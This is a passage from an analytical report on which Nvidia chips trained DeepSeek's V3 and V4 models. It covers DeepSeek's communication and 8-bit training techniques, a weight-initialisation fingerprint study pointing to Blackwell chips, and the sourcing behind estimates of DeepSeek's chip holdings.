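V3 sends each token to only eight experts, an average of two per server if the token goes to all four servers. Forwarding the tokens within a server takes about 100 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, and the H800 had 160. DeepSeek's published communication library, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), reached 153 GB/s inside a server in its own tests with V3's settings. The NVLink cut therefore did V3 little or no harm for this traffic. An H100 would have received its tokens through the same InfiniBand adapters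 at the same speed, with even more NVLink capacity to spare. The cut mattered more for other models DeepSeek might have built, such as one that sent each token to five or six experts per server.

The four-server limit can reduce quality, because a token's best expert may be in a fifth server. DeepSeek tested its routing for accuracy on smaller models before using it, but Zhao and colleagues report a result from such tests only for 8-bit training. In the company's next major model, the engineers removed the limit and redesigned how they divided the work between chips, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They presumably thought unrestricted routing was worthwhile once the system could handle the extra traffic between servers.

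DeepSeek also saved money on the network. A conventional network for more than ten thousand chips needs three layers of switches. DeepSeek instead built eight separate two-layer networks, one for each chip position in a server. Zhao and colleagues estimate the cost at $4,390 per connected chip, compared with $7,500 for three layers. Training V3 was almost exactly as fast on this network as on a conventional one. But data going to a chip in a different position has to make an extra hop inside a server, which adds delay when DeepSeek runs the model for users.

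### The processing units lost to communication

The H800 itself has to forward tokens between the two networks, so DeepSeek assigned 20 of the chip's 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) to this job. They move data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it in and out of buffers, add up the experts' results and convert number formats. DeepSeek divided the 20 SMs into ten channels. In each channel, separate groups of threads handle sending, forwarding and receiving, and the software shifts threads between these tasks as the load changes.

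The engineers wrote part of this code with custom PTX instructions. PTX is a low-level language, close to the chip's own machine code, and Nvidia's tools translate ordinary GPU programs into it. DeepSeek used the finer control that comes from writing PTX directly, and tuned the sizes of the pieces of data, to keep communication from crowding the chip's shared cache and slowing the other 112 SMs.

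DeepSeek's custom PTX instructions served one specific purpose, and PTX is part of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Some accounts wrongly took the use of PTX to mean that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA. If anything, the custom instructions made DeepSeek's software more dependent on Nvidia's chips.

Twenty SMs are 15% of the chip. While they handle traffic, their multiplication circuits sit idle, which DeepSeek describes as a significant inefficiency. H100 users accept the same loss, so it should not be attributed to the export controls. Together AI, a cloud company, documents a default of 20 SMs for DeepEP on H100s.

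Better software could also have recovered most of the sizable share of each chip that DeepSeek was giving up in 2024, on the same generation of hardware. For training like V3's, a later version of *DeepEP* needs four to six SMs where the earlier one used 24, at equal or better speed.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Eight-bit numbers raise the chip's peak speed and take half the space of 16-bit ones. But eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, which leads to two kinds of error.

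Unusually large values are one source of error in 8-bit training. Before converting a group of numbers to 8 bits, the software scales them so that the largest just fits. If one number is a thousand times larger than the rest, the rest shrink towards zero and lose nearly all their precision. The standard method uses a single scale for a whole table of numbers, so one outlier can reduce the precision of all the others. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 numbers of a token and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an outlier affects only the numbers that share its scale.

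The other error comes from adding up the thousands of small products that make up a large multiplication. The 8-bit circuits of Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of the running total. When DeepSeek tested sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. After every 128 products, the engineers therefore moved the subtotal to the chip's general-purpose circuits and added it to a 32-bit total there. These transfers take time, which helps explain why V3 used so little of the H800's peak 8-bit speed.

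As well as attention, DeepSeek kept higher precision for the component that chooses experts, the model's input and output stages, and the master copy of the parameters.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. Their loss, the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats, which DeepSeek regards as within the random variation between training runs. But when the engineers used coarser scaling for the error signals in the backward pass, the training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down instead of converging.

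The 0.25% figure comes from the smaller models, though people sometimes quote it as V3's own loss of quality. DeepSeek trained V3 only once, in mixed 8-bit precision, so there is no 16-bit V3 to compare it with. The figure also measures prediction error, not performance on tasks.

Sending data in 8 bits instead of 16 also halved the outgoing network traffic, but round-trip traffic fell by only a quarter because the results returned in 16 bits. DeepSeek tried to compress the results too, using its own logarithmic number format. Accuracy was good in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters, but encoding and decoding on the chip could add 50% to 100% in overhead, so the engineers dropped the format.

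None of this compensates for the H800's slower links between chips. The H100 adds numbers just as imprecisely, and 8-bit training would have helped its owners just as much.

### Which limit each technique addresses

| Limit | Technique | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink cut, specific to the H800 | No tensor parallelism in training | Avoids heavy traffic inside servers | Requires memory savings elsewhere |
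| Network between servers, shared with H100 clusters | One copy per server, then NVLink | Fewer InfiniBand transfers | Work for the SMs |
| | At most four servers per token | A quarter to a half less traffic | 128 experts to choose from instead of 256 |
| | DualPipe | Hides transfers behind computation and shortens idle time | Two copies of the parameters |
| | 20 SMs and custom PTX | Keeps both networks busy | 15% of the SMs |
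| | 8-bit dispatch | Half the outgoing data | Some precision |
| | Eight separate two-layer networks | Cheaper connections | Extra delay for some traffic |
| Memory and arithmetic, shared with H100 clusters | 8-bit multiplication | Up to twice the speed, less memory | Extra scaling and adding |
| | Recalculating instead of storing | Less memory | Slightly more arithmetic |

Only one technique in the table is mainly a response to the change Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Zhao and colleagues present DualPipe, the fast expert traffic and the four-server limit as ways of working within the H800's constraints. An H800 cluster does have all of these constraints, but counting every item on their list as a response to the export rules would overstate the effect of the rules several times over.

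The table sorts techniques by the bottleneck they relieve and doesn't show why DeepSeek developed them. Its rows overlap somewhat. Twenty SMs handle both NVLink and InfiniBand traffic, and with faster NVLink, DeepSeek might have divided the whole model differently, using tensor parallelism inside each server and needing fewer of the other savings.

### What DeepSeek's engineers asked of future chips

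The requests DeepSeek's engineers made to chip makers are useful evidence because engineers tend to ask for fixes to the problems that hamper them most. They mainly want a separate processor to handle network traffic, which would free the SMs for computing. They would also like a single network that handles chips in the same server and in other servers the same way, which would make the forwarding software unnecessary. For 8-bit training, they ask for more precise addition and for circuits that apply the fine-grained scales themselves. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already support such scaling.

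The H100 also lacks all of these. If the slower NVLink had been the main obstacle, it would probably be more prominent in the list.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate how fast V3 could generate text when serving users if communication were the only limit. They assume that each chip holds one expert and processes 32 tokens at a time. Over 50 GB/s InfiniBand, dispatch and combine take about 121 µs per layer. Two overlapping micro-batches double that, which over 61 layers comes to 14.8 ms per token, or 67 tokens per second for each user. In Nvidia's GB200 system, which connects 72 Blackwell chips at 900 GB/s in each direction, the theoretical ceiling is about 1,200. An H100 cluster with the same InfiniBand adapters would also be limited to 67. By this calculation, DeepSeek would have gained far more from the next generation of chips than from the unrestricted version of its own.

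By 2026 the engineers were making a more modest request of chip makers, which was to balance link speed with computing speed instead of adding bandwidth without limit. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication within a layer now takes less time than computation, so all of it can happen while the chips compute if the software splits the work finely enough. This requires that a chip's peak speed, divided by the speed of its links, not exceed the number of FLOP the model performs for each byte it sends. For the larger V4 model that number is 6,144, so each GB/s of link speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion FLOP per second. Beyond that point faster links bring little benefit.

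Part of the improvement comes from V4's wider experts. The same formula gives V3 only 4,096 FLOP per byte, because its experts are two thirds as wide. A token sent to a V4 expert therefore receives 50% more computation for the same amount of traffic. Designers can partly make up for slow links by widening a model's experts, without relying on better communication code, whichever chips they have.

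## Establishing which chips trained V3 and V4

V3's reported training run would also pass the arithmetic check if DeepSeek had used banned H100s. Training on H800s would mean that DeepSeek used a gap in the 2022 rule, while training on H100s would mean that somebody evaded the rule. The question came up again with V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026 as the smaller V4-Flash and the larger V4-Pro. This time the suspicion is that DeepSeek used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which nobody may send to China without a licence.

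### What DeepSeek has said about its chips

DeepSeek named the H800 in its V3 report, its R1 paper and a 2025 paper on hardware by its engineers. These statements are weak evidence on their own, because DeepSeek would have had good reason to write "H800" even if it had used smuggled H100s. Admitting to smuggled chips could have exposed its suppliers to prosecution and cut off its source of chips.

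The technical details are stronger evidence. DeepSeek's engineers planned V3's traffic on the assumption that NVLink was 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand. An H100's NVLink, at the same efficiency, would be about 7 times as fast. The NVLink speed that DeepSeek later measured with its communication library is also normal for an H800. So DeepSeek almost certainly had H800s and wrote V3's software for them. But that software would also run on H100s, so these details can't show that all 2,048 chips were H800s.

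If IFP is right that a cluster of 2,048 H800s probably breached the 2022 provision on supercomputers, DeepSeek also took some risk by disclosing it, which makes the disclosure a little more credible.

DeepSeek described the April 24, 2026 preview of V4 as optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Cunningham in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, and Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 systems would support the model. These statements don't establish that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips, because a company can train a model on one chip and then adapt it to run on another. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the work, so it may have used chips from both Nvidia and Huawei.

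### Ben Thompson's inference from V3's design

In January 2025 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that V3's design was evidence that DeepSeek had trained it on H800s. Thompson wrote that all of DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Thompson thought that with H100s the company would probably have used a larger cluster and far fewer optimisations for low bandwidth.

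Most of V3's techniques would help H100 owners just as much. Only the decision to train without tensor parallelism responds mainly to the H800's slower NVLink, and other developers have made that choice too.

In his alternative scenario, Thompson also assumes that a company with access to H100s would have had plenty of them. A company with two thousand smuggled H100s and no prospect of more would have had the same motive to get the most out of each one. Careful engineering can be a sign that chips were scarce, but it is weak evidence of which chips were used.

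A design choice would show that V3 was trained on H800s only if an H100 owner would avoid it because it wasted the H100's faster links. None of V3's known design choices clearly meets that test, and engineers with a mixture of both chips would also design for the slower one. The argument from V3's design makes H800s somewhat more likely, mainly because it fits the detailed figures DeepSeek published, but it doesn't rule out H100s.

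### The limits of reverse engineering

In April 2025, a national security group at the University of Virginia reported in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* that it had no technical evidence of DeepSeek circumventing the export controls. The group calculated that DeepSeek's methods could achieve the reported efficiency on 2,048 H800s, but it could not independently confirm that the company had used those chips.

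As a direct test, the group considered buying H800s, rewriting DeepSeek's low-level software and checking whether it produced a claimed training speed-up of about 45 times. The source of that figure is unclear, since even the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B gives a factor of only about 11. The group rejected the test as slow and expensive, and thought simulations could give insight but no firm answer.

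Even a perfect replication would show only that H800s could have trained the models, not that DeepSeek used them. The same problem affects any attempt to infer a model's training hardware from its quality or cost. The group called this a gap in American capability.

It suggested looking at power consumption, materials and staffing instead. Power use would hardly help distinguish an H800 from an H100, which is nearly the same chip, but it could reveal a cluster much larger than a company reports.

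### How starting weights record the chip that made them

Nineteen months later, a researcher found a way to read something about the hardware from the model itself. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* on November 12, 2026. Unemployment Labs is a nonprofit that DePue leads. The study uses only the weights (another word for parameters) that the developers themselves released. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, gives a fuller account of the method, which goes like this:

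1. Before training begins, software gives every weight a starting value. In PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, a generator called Philox calculates these values from a single number, the seed. They look random, but the same seed and settings always produce the same values.
2. The chip divides this work among many threads, which are small tasks that run in parallel. When there are enough values to fill, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's SMs. Every thread has its own sequence of numbers and places them at regular intervals, so the number of SMs determines where each number ends up.
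3. Training then changes most of the weights, but some stay almost exactly as they were. Among these are the weights reserved for words that never occur in the training text. Other weights keep a weak statistical relationship to their starting values.
4. The researchers try different combinations of seed and thread count and keep the one that best reproduces the surviving pattern.
5. They check that combination, without adjusting it, on weights they had left out of the search.

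A small example shows why the number of threads matters. Suppose thread A produces the numbers A1, A2, A3 and so on, thread B produces B1, B2, B3 and so on, and the threads take turns filling a row of eight positions.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | A3 | B3 |
| With four threads | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |

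Each thread's sequence is the same in both cases, but from the fourth position on, the two rows no longer agree. Someone who knows the sequences can therefore work out from the finished row how many threads filled it. Real chips use hundreds of thousands of threads:

| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H800, H100 SXM and H200 (Hopper) | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200 and B300 (Blackwell) | 148 | 303,104 |
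| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 152 | 311,296 |

*SeedPrints*, a paper on tracing which models descend from which, supports the idea that traces of the starting values survive training. It describes small biases in an untrained model's predictions that depend on the seed and can identify the model later. The paper examines predictions rather than the order of the weights, so it makes the study's premise more believable but doesn't test the study's hardware claims.

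### How well the method works

The search covered about six trillion combinations, enough for some to match by luck. The study measures each match in sigma, the distance from what random variation would produce. Unemployment Labs calculates that the best accidental match in a search this size would reach about 8 sigma. It found Blackwell patterns in six Chinese models, and the strongest evidence for each is between 49 and 1,385 sigma. The weakest single test it reports is 20 sigma.

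Luck is therefore not a serious explanation. But a high sigma can't rule out a different chip that divides the work among the same number of threads. DePue found that AMD's MI300X can produce the same layouts if an engineer sets it up to use only 148 or 152 of its processing units.

The researchers distinguished between Nvidia and AMD chips using a calculation that the two round slightly differently. In V4-Flash they found 377 values where the results should differ. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none. The same check was inconclusive for V4-Pro and the other four models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for these, because a laboratory would have had to configure a whole cluster in an odd way for no obvious reason. Training on AMD chips would also make little difference to the policy debate, since exporting the MI300X to China requires an American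 licence too.

DePue then ran the generator on real chips. *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026) reports that standard PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's starting weights with a correlation above 0.99, and that 445 of those rows matched in every bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. This is the most convincing result in the study because it doesn't depend on a statistical model of what could happen by chance.

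The study also includes 24 models whose developers had publicly stated what hardware they used, and its readings agreed with all 24 statements. For example, Nvidia says it used the GB200 for one phase of training its Nemotron-3 Ultra model, and the weights show the expected 152 SMs. This is a good record, but by the usual 95% standard it is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. That figure assumes the models are independent cases, which models from the same developer may not be.

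### What the study found in DeepSeek's models

V3 has the 132-SM layout of a Hopper chip. V4-Flash has the 148-SM layout of a B200 or B300, and V4-Pro has the 152-SM layout of a GB200 or GB300. If DePue is right about both V4 models, DeepSeek had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system.

Three other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, moved from Hopper to Blackwell layouts during 2026. The latest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still have Hopper layouts. These results make the method more credible, since it would be suspect if it found Blackwell layouts everywhere or in models from before the chips were available.

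For V3, though, the study can't distinguish the H800 from the H100 SXM or H200, because all three have 132 SMs and leave the same pattern. Unemployment Labs lists the H800 beside V3 in its results, but it takes that from DeepSeek's disclosure, so the study is not independent evidence for either the H800 or the H100. Everyone already expected Hopper chips, and choosing between the legal H800 and the banned chips still depends on DeepSeek's account, the technical details that fit it, and how much weight one gives to the allegations that the company also held H100s.

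The study can't show when DeepSeek started using Blackwell either. R1 began as a copy of V3's base model, so its weights trace back to V3's start on Hopper chips, whichever chips DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning. The next evidence comes from V4, sixteen months after V3, and DeepSeek could have started using Blackwell at any point in between.

#### The estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3

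Unemployment Labs also estimated how many chips each model needed. It used the usual rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token, an assumed utilisation of 35% and an assumed run length, because the layout of the weights holds no information about the number of chips. For V3, this gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, which is consistent with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

The agreement does not independently confirm the chip count, because the estimate repeats the earlier check of V3's arithmetic. The number of training tokens comes from DeepSeek, and 35% is also the utilisation that DeepSeek's reported hours imply. The remaining input is the length of the run. DePue assumed two to three months for most of the models, but a run that long would have needed only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips at the H800's 16-bit peak. A result of 2,000 to 2,500 chips implies a run of about 44 to 55 days, close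 to the 54 that DeepSeek reported.

The estimates for V4 are even less certain. The best estimate for V4-Flash is 1,000 to 1,500 Blackwells, with a full range of 250 to 4,500. For V4-Pro, it is 2,000 to 2,500, with a full range of 750 to 6,000. Antipov gives about 3,000 for V4-Pro, perhaps from a different version of the study. DePue has little confidence in these numbers, which depend on the assumption that DeepSeek trained each model on the kind of chip that created its starting weights.

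### From starting weights to training, location and law

Creating the starting weights is a very small part of the work, so a laboratory could do it on one machine and train the model on another. It could also use several kinds of chip during a long run. Mixtures do occur, as in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, where most of the weights come from the company's Hopper period but a small part has a Blackwell layout.

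Still, it is reasonable to think that DeepSeek trained V4 at least largely on Blackwell chips. Engineers normally create the weights at the start of the training job, on the cluster that will run it, and have little reason to do otherwise. The 24 known models support this, since their layouts matched the training hardware that most of their developers had announced. The main weakness of this evidence is that these developers were willing to talk about their hardware, and a company with something to hide might behave differently. But a company that wanted to hide its Blackwell chips would be unlikely to create the weights on them and then train on less controversial ones.

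Much of the press coverage skipped this step. Tom's Hardware put the training claim in its headline, *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. DePue's own announcement, reproduced in PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026), claimed "conclusive forensic evidence" that the laboratories had built their newest models on Blackwell. The study is worded more carefully and is the better guide. It describes the pattern as supporting the inference about training "without proving" it.

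A Blackwell layout also does not show where the chips were or who owned them, so it cannot establish on its own that they were smuggled. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. DeepSeek could have done the same, which may or may not have been legal. Unemployment Labs states that its findings do not establish a violation of the export rules.

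### Replication and criticism so far

Four days after publication, Antipov noted that nobody had yet independently confirmed all of the findings. DePue has published code and selected weights for five models, including V3, so that others can rerun the comparisons. Jones (2026) points out in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim* that releasing code is not the same as independent replication. People who rerun the code are still relying on the rows that DePue chose.

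In a proper replication, another team would download the weights from DeepSeek's own page, pick the surviving rows itself, and run the generator on a B300 and an H100 to see which chip reproduced those rows. The team would have to match DePue's software closely because, according to PyTorch's documentation, the same seed can give different results on different versions and platforms. A failure could therefore come from mismatched software, but a success on the B300 alone would be hard to explain away. The test requires neither DeepSeek's cooperation nor secret information, which is an advantage over evidence from unnamed sources.

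The method may be less useful for future models because laboratories now know about it and can overwrite the surviving values before they release a model. Some models have no readable pattern even without overwriting, so a missing pattern is not evidence that a developer avoided Nvidia's chips.

### The earlier allegations about V4

People had accused DeepSeek of using Blackwell chips for almost a year before the study. In December 2025 *The Information* reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips had reached China through countries where Nvidia's customers could legally install them. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence for the story and that such smuggling seemed far-fetched, though it would follow up any tip. This reply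 casts doubt on the alleged route but does not deny that DeepSeek had Blackwells. Nvidia also has an interest in the matter, because evidence of large-scale smuggling strengthens the case for tighter rules on its sales.

A senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, February 2026). The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

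The two accusations may not be independent, since the journalists' sources and the official could have been relying on the same information. DePue's study is a different kind of evidence and points to the same chip generation, which makes the official's account more credible on this point than it was in February. The official was less accurate about other things. The official expected the model to be released as early as the following week, but V4 came out two months later. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips, but at least one, which the company may not have known about, was still in the published weights.

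The study gives technical support to one part of the story but does not confirm the rest. Its findings are equally consistent with a rented cluster in Malaysia and a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Evidence about the location would have to come from other sources, such as shipping records or the power use of a particular site. The University of Virginia group recommended power use as one of the clues to check.

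The table lists V4-Flash's start on Blackwell chips as established, because the bit-for-bit match on a B300 and the check against AMD leave no known alternative. V4-Pro has had neither test, so its start on Blackwell is only very likely.

| Model | Established | Likely | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | The reported run is feasible on 2,048 H800s. The starting weights have a Hopper layout. | DeepSeek trained it on H800s, in about the number it reported. | Whether H100s or H200s did some of the work |
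| V4-Flash | DeepSeek created the starting weights on a B200 or B300. | Blackwell chips did most or all of the training. | How many chips, where they were, whether DeepSeek owned or rented them, whether anyone broke the law, and how much Huawei's chips contributed |
| V4-Pro | The starting weights have a 152-SM layout. | Very likely, the weights began on a GB200 or GB300. Probably, Blackwell chips also did most of the training. | The same as for V4-Flash, and whether specially configured AMD chips created the weights |

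## Estimating how many chips DeepSeek held

DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, but estimates of its whole stock range from about 13,000 to 60,000 chips. The estimates differ in which types of chip they include and how heavily they rely on unnamed sources. Nearly all of them describe the winter of 2024–25, when V3 and R1 came out.

### High-Flyer's A100s

The best-documented chips are the A100s that High-Flyer bought before the controls. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with Liang Wenfeng in the Chinese magazine 暗涌Waves, reports about 10,000 A100s in Fire-Flyer II, a cluster that cost a billion yuan. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers on how they built the cluster, gives the same number of chips. An earlier machine had 1,100 GPUs.

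High-Flyer also published operating figures that allow a rough check. In one year, its cluster ran for 56.74 million GPU-hours with at least 96% of its capacity occupied. Ten thousand chips would have run for about 84 million hours at that rate, so the cluster averaged only about 6,700 chips. But High-Flyer says it doubled the cluster's capacity that year. An increase from 5,000 chips to 10,000 after eight months would produce almost exactly that average.

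Sources disagree about when High-Flyer bought the chips. NSDPI's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025), a brief from the University of Virginia, dates the purchase to 2020. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis dates it to 2021, and the *Financial Times*, cited by CSIS, reported only that High-Flyer had the chips by mid-2022. All these dates are before October 2022, so the purchase needed no licence.

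It is less clear how much of the cluster DeepSeek could use. In the year the operating figures cover, 27% of the hours were spare capacity that High-Flyer gave to research, which suggests that the fund's own work took most of the rest. The split has probably changed since then. But High-Flyer and its subsidiary DeepSeek share these chips, so crediting each with 10,000 A100s counts the same cluster twice.

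### The H800s behind DeepSeek's service

DeepSeek has never said how many H800s it bought in 2023. It did reveal how many it was using on one particular day, in a description of its online service that Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. The figures cover the 24 hours up to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. V3 and R1 together occupied 226.75 servers on average and 278 at the peak, and each server held eight H800s:

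- 226.75 × 8 = 1,814 chips on average
- 278 × 8 = 2,224 chips at the peak

DeepSeek therefore had at least 2,224 H800s, 176 more than it had used to train V3. This minimum is reliable because the company was showing how efficiently it served its users, so it had no reason to exaggerate the number of chips it needed.

Any estimate of how far DeepSeek's total exceeded 2,224 H800s depends partly on what the company meant by "all nodes" (servers). It wrote that it ran the service on all nodes at busy times of day and moved some of them to research and training at night. Taken literally, 278 servers were the entire H800 fleet, and researchers had no H800s during the daytime peak. That would be odd for a company so devoted to research, though demand was exceptional in the weeks after R1's release. DeepSeek may have meant only all the servers it had set aside for the service.

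One of two other estimates comes from *DeepSeek interview 2025 01 27*, an anonymously posted summary of a private discussion. A participant mentioned "possibly 3,000 H800 cards" and attributed the figure to public information. Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* appears to translate notes from the same meeting, so the two pages count as one source. The summary also says that DeepSeek had bought no banned chips, which outsiders could hardly have known.

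SemiAnalysis estimates about 10,000 H800s. Neither number comes with documents, and both are compatible with the lower bound.

### The H20s: ordered or delivered?

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the revised rule of October 2023 ended sales of the H800. According to heise's *DeepSeek*, the H20 has full-speed NVLink and 96 gigabytes of fast memory, but far less computing power. The Commerce Department banned its sale to China on April 15, 2025, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. Chinese companies could buy it legally until then, so the only open question about DeepSeek's H20s is how many it had.

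DeepSeek is usually said to have held 30,000 H20s, a figure derived from SemiAnalysis's *DeepSeek Debates*. In that article, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's Hopper chips at about 50,000, including 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. That leaves 30,000 for the H20s, but the article says of these that DeepSeek had "orders for many more". CSIS and heise count all 30,000 as chips DeepSeek already had.

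DeepSeek's account of its service makes it hard to believe that 30,000 H20s had arrived. Producing text for users depends heavily on memory speed, where the H20 is strong, and Patel and colleagues write that DeepSeek had benefited from using H20s for this work. A company with that many H20s would surely use them to serve users and save its H800s for training. Yet DeepSeek stated that it served V3 and R1 entirely on H800s. It may have used the H20s for something else, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, or its statement may have been incomplete. The simplest explanation is that few H20s were running by the end of February.

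### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

The well-known estimate that DeepSeek held 50,000 chips goes back to Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis. In late 2024, before the full release of R1, the ChinaTalk newsletter's introduction to the company, *Deepseek*, reported Patel's guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips.

On January 23, 2025, Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously", according to Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025). Baptista noted in Reuters that Wang gave no evidence. heise suggests a misunderstanding, since the H800 and H20 are also Hopper chips and "50,000 Hoppers" could easily have become "50,000 H100s". The timing fits this explanation, though Wang did not name a source.

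Patel and colleagues published their breakdown eight days later. It was more detailed than the earlier guess, but it came from the same analyst, so it can't count as confirmation. CSIS says it was based on anonymous industry sources. SemiAnalysis follows the chip trade closely and may well have good sources, but its numbers are round, and it introduces them with "we believe".

The other evidence in the article is thin. DeepSeek's job advertisements offered access to tens of thousands of GPUs, but if the company had only the A100s and a few thousand H800s, that would be an exaggeration, not a complete fabrication. Patel and colleagues also argued that DeepSeek had left the computing figures out of its R1 paper to hide how many chips it had. The figures DeepSeek published in September 2025 were for 512 H800s and don't support either side.

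#### What the server-cost estimate adds

Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. SemiAnalysis almost certainly calculated the cost from the number of chips, so if the count is wrong, the cost is wrong too, although press reports often present them as two separate findings. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates* quotes the same article with $1.3 billion instead of $1.6 billion, which suggests that the figure is not firm.

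A total of $1.6 billion for 60,000 chips comes to about $27,000 each, including a share of the server. According to CyberScoop, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that High-Flyer initially invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek. That would buy roughly 16,000 chips at this price, if DeepSeek spent the money on nothing else.

But High-Flyer could have bought more chips on its own account, and Liang is very rich. 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), a Chinese report on DeepSeek's first outside funding round, puts Liang's own contribution at about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion). The known finances are therefore compatible with 60,000 chips but give no particular reason to believe DeepSeek held that many.

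#### One estimate in many publications

The totals of 50,000 and 60,000 come from the same estimate. The lower one counts only Hopper chips, and the higher one adds High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. CyberScoop mentions the A100 cluster before giving the 60,000 total, so a reader who adds the two would count the A100s twice and get 70,000.

Later sources stated the estimate more strongly. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" the chips, which it shared with High-Flyer and which were also used for trading. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* stated that the company "has a fleet of" 50,000. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP announced its investigation of DeepSeek in a press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), which described the model as "reportedly developed using over 60,000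 Nvidia chips", implying that all of them were used to develop it.

Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses 'Profound' Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025) shows that the committee took its total from SemiAnalysis. Nine days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), dropped the word "reportedly" and stated that Nvidia chips had been "illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek through shell companies and other sellers. FDD reports that the committee also cited the arrest of three people in Singapore who had allegedly sold advanced Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. The arrests are relevant to whether chips were smuggled, but they don't provide a total.

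Heise, CSIS, Tom's Hardware, OODA Loop, CyberScoop, Claims Journal and the committee all give a total of 50,000 or 60,000 chips, but all seven rely on SemiAnalysis, so their agreement adds no evidence for the original estimate. A reader can usually spot such repetition by the breakdown of the total, because independent investigators would be unlikely to arrive at the same round numbers.

The committee also asked Nvidia about customers in eleven Asian countries that had bought more than 499 AI chips since 2020. Nvidia replied that it followed the government's directions "to the letter". Documents that the company handed over appear in a letter from the committee's chairman to the Commerce Secretary, House Select Committee on the CCP (2026). They show that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek train more efficiently, and they list 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours for training V3. That figure exactly matches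 DeepSeek's published total, so Nvidia was probably quoting it. The letter doesn't give a number of chips. The chairman would have had good reason to include a large one, though Nvidia's records would not necessarily show chips that reached DeepSeek through smugglers.

### The alleged H100s

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 10,000 banned H100s is the only published figure that comes with a breakdown. In January 2025, Sherwood News found reports of H100s being smuggled into China but no evidence that any had gone to DeepSeek.

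In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s. Taipei Times (2025) and NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* both carried the same Reuters story. The official said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls and was seeking remote access to American chips in data centres there. The official declined to say whether the evasion had worked.

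That refusal leaves open what "access" means. DeepSeek could have had smuggled H100s in China or rented H100s in another country. Rented chips would add to its total compute without being smuggled into China, though their owner could cut off access. The claim that "DeepSeek owns thousands of H100s" goes beyond the official's statement, which specified neither ownership nor a number.

Nvidia told Reuters that it did not support parties that had violated the controls and that it was effectively out of the Chinese data-centre market, but it neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had H100s. The official may have known things that SemiAnalysis did not, so the official's claim is the only one about large Hopper holdings that could be independent of SemiAnalysis. It seems reasonable to think that DeepSeek had access to some H100s, but the figure of 10,000 still depends on one firm's unnamed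 sources.

### Converting the mix into H100s

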